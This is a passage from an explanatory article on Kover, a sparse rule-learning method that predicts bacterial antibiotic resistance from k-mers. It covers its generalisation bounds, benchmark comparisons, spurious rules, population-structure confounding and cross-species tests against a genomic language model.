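Drouin and colleagues derived a similar bound for decision trees in 2019. Its complexity term also accounts for the shape of the tree and the class at each leaf. With two classes, this term is about four nats larger for a tree of three rules than for a conjunction of three rules, a small difference next to the roughly 16 nats that each k-mer adds. Selecting trees by this bound also shortened them, from 13.3 rules to 7.0 for *E. coli*, with almost the same accuracy.

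### Laviolette's trade between sparsity and margin

The bound above rewards only short models with few errors. Support vector machines instead maximize the margin between the boundary and the nearest examples. In 2005, Laviolette, Marchand and Shah combined the two principles in *A PAC-Bayes approach to the Set Covering Machine*.

Their rules were balls. If every radius between a and b separates the training examples equally well, the learner need not specify the radius precisely. In the PAC-Bayesian approach, it assigns equal probability to every radius from 0 to some large distance R before seeing the data. Afterwards, it spreads its choice evenly over the interval from a to b, and the ball adds ln(R/(b − a)) nats to the complexity term of the bound. An interval one tenth as long as R adds 2.3 nats, and one a thousandth as long adds 6.9. A model with more balls can therefore have a better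 guarantee than one with fewer if its intervals are wide enough.

Strictly, the guarantee covers a randomised classifier that draws new radii from the intervals each time it makes a prediction. In practice, one would use a classifier that takes a majority vote over all the radii, and its error rate is at most twice that of the randomised classifier.

On seven standard datasets, Laviolette and colleagues' new algorithm made fewer test errors than the old one on five and more on two. The only statistically significant difference was on US congressional votes, where errors fell from 27 to 12 out of 200. The new models were also larger, and so harder to read, growing from 10 balls to 18 on the votes dataset and from 3 to 11 on a credit dataset.

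A k-mer is either present or absent, so Kover's rules have no radius and no margin in this sense. The closest counterpart is a long list of equivalent rules. When 616 k-mers in *ermB* would all serve equally well, the same reasoning could reduce the number of nats needed to specify one by ln 616, or 6.4. Kover's bound does not include this reduction.

### From short rules to neural networks

Laviolette's former collaborators have since applied sample compression to large models such as neural networks. Bazinet and colleagues extended his 2005 bound from counting errors to other losses, including the one that neural networks are trained to minimise. They obtained a compression set with Pick-To-Learn, a procedure developed by other researchers. It finds the training example on which the network does worst, adds it to the compression set, retrains the network on that set alone, and repeats.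 Running the procedure again on the stored examples rebuilds the same network.

They tested this on DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million parameters, by training it to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews. The compression set contained 0.8% of the training examples. The network misclassified 5.6% of the test reviews, against 4.2% with ordinary training, and the bound on its error rate was 13.9% at 99% confidence. The number of parameters does not appear in the bound because the stored examples and the procedure determine all of them, and k is absent from Kover's bound for the same reason. But the resulting network is no easier to read than any other, whereas Kover's models are readable because they are short, which is also why they have a guarantee.

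Pick-To-Learn still requires training the network in a special way. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) removes this requirement by training a second model that has a good guarantee, then counting how often it disagrees with the original network on fresh examples, which need no labels. The original network's error rate is at most the upper limit on the second model's error rate plus an upper limit on the rate of disagreement. For a network that misclassifies 0.5% of handwritten digits, the best limit was 1.8%. For one that misclassifies 5.8% of small colour photographs, it was 17.4%, compared with 57.1% when the second model came from Pick-To-Learn.

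The two best results came from training the second model on a random subset of the data and testing it on the rest. Because the subset was random, the bound needed no penalty for choosing it and was the same as for an ordinary test set.

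## Testing the models

Because the guarantee is loose, the best evidence of the models' error rates comes from genomes not used in training. Laviolette's group ran two large tests on such genomes, and other researchers have since tried Kover on their own collections.

### Seventeen datasets in 2016

In the first test, Drouin and colleagues chose the settings by five-fold cross-validation on the training genomes and averaged the test error over their ten random splits. The baseline always predicted the more common class.

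For azithromycin resistance in *C. difficile*, the set covering machine was wrong on 3.0% of the test genomes, compared with 44.6% for the baseline, and used 3.3 rules on average. Its error was below 10% on 12 of the 17 datasets. The other five were all from *M. tuberculosis* or *P. aeruginosa*. The worst was pyrazinamide resistance in tuberculosis, where its error was 31.8% and the baseline's was 34.7%. Five of the six alternatives did worse than the baseline on that dataset, although the article states that all the algorithms beat it.

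Drouin and colleagues suspected that the errors in predicting pyrazinamide resistance came from poor sequencing, too few examples, or influences on resistance outside the DNA sequence. Poor sequencing can't be the whole explanation, because the error rate for isoniazid was only 2.1% in the same tuberculosis collection. Another likely reason is that many different mutations scattered along the gene *pncA* can cause pyrazinamide resistance, and a few 31-letter k-mers cannot cover them all.

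The closest competitor was an L1-regularized support vector machine, which computes a weighted sum of k-mers but sets most of the weights to zero. The set covering machine did at least as well on 11 of the 17 datasets, but its advantage was not statistically significant over either the support vector machine (p = 0.179) or decision trees (p = 0.074). The article describes the set covering machine's models as the sparsest and most accurate, but against these two methods only the claim about sparsity is well supported. The support vector machine used between 26 and 36,686 k-mers, depending on the dataset, while the set covering machine never averaged more than five.

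The comparison was also uneven, since both competing methods were given only the million k-mers most strongly linked to resistance. When Drouin and colleagues restricted the set covering machine in the same way, its azithromycin error rose from 3.0% to 7.5%, slightly worse than the support vector machine's 6.4%. Its advantage on that dataset seems to have come from searching all the k-mers, not from rules being better than weighted sums.

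### 107 datasets in 2019

In a second, much broader test, Drouin and colleagues took every combination of species and antibiotic in the PATRIC database that had at least 25 resistant and 25 susceptible genomes. This gave 107 datasets, covering 12 species and 56 antibiotics. They trained on 80% of each dataset, chose models by the bound, and again repeated everything ten times. Of the models, 95% had an accuracy above 80%, 45% had one above 95%, and none fell below 70%.

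These percentages mean little without the baseline. A dataset with 25 resistant and 475 susceptible genomes would have qualified for the study, and always answering "susceptible" would be 95% accurate on it. For a closer comparison, Drouin and colleagues used the 12 fairly balanced datasets on which they also tested bound selection. The table shows six of them, with the average number of k-mers in brackets. L1 logistic regression is another weighted sum with most weights set to zero.

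| Species and antibiotic | Majority class | Set covering machine | L1 logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A. baumannii*, imipenem | 0.644 | 0.849 (2.7) | 0.880 (3,980) |
| *E. coli*, amoxicillin/clavulanic acid | 0.697 | 0.818 (4.6) | 0.792 (3,727) |
| *S. enterica*, chloramphenicol | 0.709 | 0.913 (1.0) | 0.925 (991) |
| *P. aeruginosa*, levofloxacin | 0.588 | 0.939 (1.2) | 0.937 (88) |
| *C. difficile*, moxifloxacin | 0.599 | 0.982 (1.0) | 0.957 (122) |
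| *S. aureus*, methicillin | 0.544 | 0.987 (1.0) | 0.988 (231) |

The *E. coli* model is 81.8% accurate. Always predicting "susceptible" would be 69.7% accurate, so the model eliminates only about 40% of the baseline's errors. The *S. aureus* model eliminates 97% of its baseline's errors with a single k-mer.

Sparsity reduced accuracy most clearly on *A. baumannii*. Logistic regression classified three more genomes in every hundred correctly than the set covering machine did, and a support vector machine using all the k-mers did slightly better, at 88.6%. A hospital that sequences every isolate anyway might reasonably prefer the extra accuracy, but a biologist looking for the cause of resistance would have to trace nearly 4,000 k-mers instead of three. *A. baumannii* is the exception, however. Across the 12 datasets, the set covering machine and L1 logistic regression did not differ significantly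 in accuracy (p = 0.879), so short models usually lose little or no accuracy.

### Accurate predictions from the wrong gene

The 2016 model for streptomycin resistance in tuberculosis has a single rule, which detects a change in *katG*, the gene behind isoniazid resistance, although the two drugs work in different ways. Its error was still only 5.0%, against a baseline of 43.5%. Drouin and colleagues found that 95.6% of the isolates in the streptomycin data had the same label in the isoniazid data, probably because patients had received both drugs. A perfect test for isoniazid resistance would therefore be wrong about streptomycin only about 4.4% of the time. A test set cannot expose this mistake because the same correlation holds there, so someone has to read the rule and know what the gene does.

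They proposed a way to correct such mistakes. A laboratory engineers a bacterium with the genetic change that the rule detects, then tests whether it survives the antibiotic. If the change doesn't cause resistance, the user deletes the k-mer and all its equivalents from the data and trains again. For streptomycin, the early rounds produced rules in *katG* and in *rpoB*, the gene behind rifampicin resistance. It took six rounds to reach *rpsL*, a known cause of streptomycin resistance.

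For this demonstration, Drouin and colleagues checked each rule against published research instead of engineering bacteria in a laboratory. This works for streptomycin because biologists already know how resistance to it arises. With a new drug, each round could require new laboratory work, and the literature would not show when to stop.

A small loss of accuracy after a deletion does not prove that the deleted rule was spurious. In *S. pneumoniae*, a model used the gene *pbp1a* to separate highly penicillin-resistant isolates from susceptible ones, with an error of 1.3%. With every k-mer in that gene deleted, the next model used *pbp2b* and had an error of 1.7%. Changes in both genes contribute to high-level resistance and tend to occur together.

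Even the azithromycin model includes a doubtful rule, based on a k-mer from a gene for a penicillin-binding protein, which is relevant to ceftriaxone but not to azithromycin. In that collection, 92.7% of the azithromycin-resistant isolates also resisted ceftriaxone. The *pncA* rule in the kanamycin tree is similar and probably reflects treatment history. Such rules could stop working if doctors began to prescribe the drugs in different combinations. The 2019 article also lists possible new resistance mechanisms, which still need laboratory testing.

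### Kover on other researchers' collections

Hicks, Wheeler and colleagues (2019) ran the first large outside test in *Evaluation of parameters affecting performance and reliability of machine learning-based antibiotic susceptibility*. They used seven collections of gonorrhoea genomes, with 204 to 1,102 isolates each, and 1,560 *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and 702 *Acinetobacter baumannii* genomes. They trained Kover's set covering machine, with at most five rules, and random forests, which combine the votes of 1,000 decision trees. As in 2016, they trained on two thirds of the data and repeated this ten times. They reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares: the share of resistant isolates a model gets right and the share of susceptible isolates it gets right. A program that always gives the same answer scores 50%, however uneven the classes are.

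In gonorrhoea, balanced accuracy in predicting ciprofloxacin resistance was at least 93% with every method and collection. For azithromycin, it ranged from 57% to 94%. Ciprofloxacin resistance comes mostly from mutations in one or two genes, while azithromycin resistance has arisen many times in different ways, some of them poorly understood.

The azithromycin labels were also less certain. To label an isolate, a laboratory measures the lowest drug concentration that stops it from growing and compares that with an official threshold. The European and American thresholds for azithromycin differ by a factor of four, and a third of the isolates fell between them, so their labels depended on which threshold Hicks and colleagues used. Removing isolates close to the threshold improved the models, but they still did worse than the ciprofloxacin models.

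For ciprofloxacin, Hicks and colleagues also tried predicting resistance from a single known mutation in the gene *gyrA*. In *Klebsiella*, this had a balanced accuracy of 92.5%, slightly better than the set covering machine and much better than the random forest. In *Acinetobacter*, it reached 97.5%, about the same as the set covering machine and again much better than the random forest. Kover was therefore nearly as accurate as the known mutation without using any prior biological knowledge, but someone who already knew the mutation would have gained no accuracy by using Kover.

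The set covering machine also did significantly better on its *Klebsiella* training genomes than on the test genomes. Hicks and colleagues took this as a sign of possible overfitting, a risk that short models limit but do not remove. Drouin and colleagues had not found overfitting in 2016.

Finally, they checked whether a model trained on some gonorrhoea collections would work on another, though only for random forests and azithromycin. For all but one of the collections tested, a forest trained on the other collections did significantly worse than one trained on isolates from the same collection.

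### Related bacteria

One reason models predict less accurately on new datasets is population structure, the relatedness of bacteria within lineages. When a resistant bacterium spreads, its descendants inherit the resistance gene along with the rest of its genome. Thousands of k-mers that play no part in resistance then occur mainly in resistant bacteria, and a learning algorithm can select any of them instead of k-mers from the resistance gene. A random split does not reveal this problem because it puts close relatives in both the training and the test set. The test error then has the same weakness as the bound, since both assume independent genomes.

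In *Biased sampling driven by bacterial population structure confounds machine learning prediction*, Yu, Wheeler and Barquist (2025) measured this effect on more than 24,000 genomes from five species. They divided each species into clades, the large branches of its family tree. They then removed either the resistant or the susceptible members of one clade from the training data and tested the model on 20 resistant and 20 susceptible genomes from that clade.

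The models tended to predict that the clade's members were susceptible when trained without resistant examples from it, and resistant when trained without susceptible ones. They had apparently learned to recognise the clade instead of the resistance. They performed far worse than on random splits. Removing the same kinds of genomes from a different clade did not have this effect. Adding training data from all the remaining clades helped somewhat, but the models were still heavily biased towards one prediction.

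Yu and colleagues used LightGBM rather than Kover. LightGBM combines many decision trees, and their features were single-letter differences and the presence or absence of whole genes. The problem is probably not specific to those choices, since they got similar results on some of the *Klebsiella* data with unitigs, the variable-length relatives of k-mers. In 2019, Drouin and colleagues left correcting for population structure to future work, but suggested that existing techniques for preventing unwanted bias in models might help.

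How much this matters depends on what the model is for. If every member of a lineage is resistant, recognising the lineage gives the right prediction without explaining the mechanism. The prediction fails when a susceptible lineage acquires resistance, which is what a surveillance programme would want to detect.

### When relatives are kept apart

Hu, Meyer and colleagues (2024) made the broadest comparison that includes Kover, in *Assessing computational predictions of antimicrobial resistance phenotypes from microbial genomes*. They tested Kover on 78 species-antibiotic combinations, alongside three other learning methods (PhenotypeSeeker, Seq2Geno2Pheno and one by Aytan-Aktug), a simple learning baseline and ResFinder. In *ResFinder*, Florensa, Kaas and colleagues (2022) describe ResFinder as a free online tool that identifies known resistance genes in a genome and predicts resistance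 from them. Because it relies on a curated catalogue, it does not pick up lineage markers from a biased training set, but it can miss uncatalogued mechanisms.

Hu and colleagues divided the data three ways: at random, by family tree, and by sequence similarity. The last two are meant to keep related genomes from appearing in both training and test sets. Hu's accompanying dataset (2024) has random and similarity-based divisions for all 78 combinations and tree-based ones for 67.

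Kover ranked first among the learning methods more often than any other. The learning methods generally did best on bacteria closely related to those in the training data, while ResFinder did best on divergent ones. PhenotypeSeeker, the runner-up, gives less weight to isolates with close relatives in the data, according to the review *Bacterial genome-wide association studies* (2025). Kover, which has no such weighting, still came first more often, so the weighting alone does not seem to give a large advantage.

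A random split can be a more realistic test than one that keeps relatives of the test bacteria out of the training data. An abstract on the website of Mila, the Québec AI institute, compares estimates from both kinds of split with results on a separate clinical dataset, using models based on k-mers. Random splits gave the closer estimate in every case, probably because the patients' bacteria had close relatives in the training data. This would often be true in a hospital that trains on its own past isolates, so a random split is a reasonable guide to performance there, but not for a new lineage or another country.

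ResFinder's advantage on divergent genomes also depends on its catalogue. *Uncovering species- and drug-class-specific antimicrobial resistance mechanisms from large-scale whole-genome sequencing data* (2026) compares it with newer learning models on 20,296 genomes from five species. It uses the F1 score, which combines the share of resistant bacteria that a method detects with the share of its resistance predictions that are right. The learning models had a higher average score in all five species. The gap was largest in *A. baumannii*, where they averaged 0.939 and ResFinder 0.560, because ResFinder had no catalogue of resistance mutations for that species. The comparison did not include Kover, so Kover's 2024 ranking does not show how it would perform against these newer models.

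### Unseen species and genomic language models

A much harder test is to keep whole species out of the training data. In *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models*, a master's thesis at Columbia University, Tai (2025) did this with Kover's set covering machine and six antibiotics, repeating the split up to three times. The table gives the range of F1 scores on the training data and on species that Tai didn't use for training or tuning.

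| Antibiotic | Training F1 | F1 on unseen species |
|---|---|---|
| Ampicillin | 0.68–0.84 | 0.12–0.91 |
| Ciprofloxacin | 0.39–0.88 | 0.27–0.35 |
| Erythromycin | 0.67–0.78 | undefined to 0.84 |
| Gentamicin | 0.56–0.65 | 0.08–0.33 |
| Tetracycline | 0.51–0.74 | 0.25–0.35 |
| Tigecycline | 0.07–0.12 | undefined |

A score is undefined when, for example, the model never predicts resistance. This happened with tigecycline, to which only about 5% of the genomes were resistant. For gentamicin and tetracycline, the scores on unseen species were roughly half the training scores or less. Tai's explanation is that a 31-letter k-mer that predicts resistance in *E. coli* may not occur in *Klebsiella*, even when both species carry the same kind of resistance gene.

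Drouin and colleagues used Kover differently, training a separate model for each species. The training scores suggest that one short rule model fit so many species poorly. About 65% of the ampicillin genomes were resistant, so a program that called all of them resistant would have an F1 score of about 0.79, within the range of Kover's training scores.

Tai's alternative used Evo, a language model trained on DNA sequences instead of text. Evo converts each stretch of about 4,000 letters into 4,096 numbers, and Tai compared two ways of combining these numbers into a description of the whole genome. The first computed averages and other summary statistics. The second, MiniRocket, looked for local patterns, such as those a resistance gene might leave. A simple classifier then gave each genome the label of the genomes most similar to it.

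For ampicillin, on the unseen species that Tai used for tuning, this classifier had an F1 score of 0.982 with MiniRocket and 0.901 with summary statistics. Kover's scores on those species ranged from 0.02 to 0.87. The 0.901 is misleading, because with summary statistics the classifier was barely better than chance at ranking resistant genomes above susceptible ones (0.515, where 0.5 is chance). With MiniRocket, its ranking score was 0.926. But on the species kept back for the final test, summary statistics did better than MiniRocket with most classifiers. Tai attributes the reversal to a different mix of resistance mechanisms, with fewer of the mobile genes that MiniRocket detects well.
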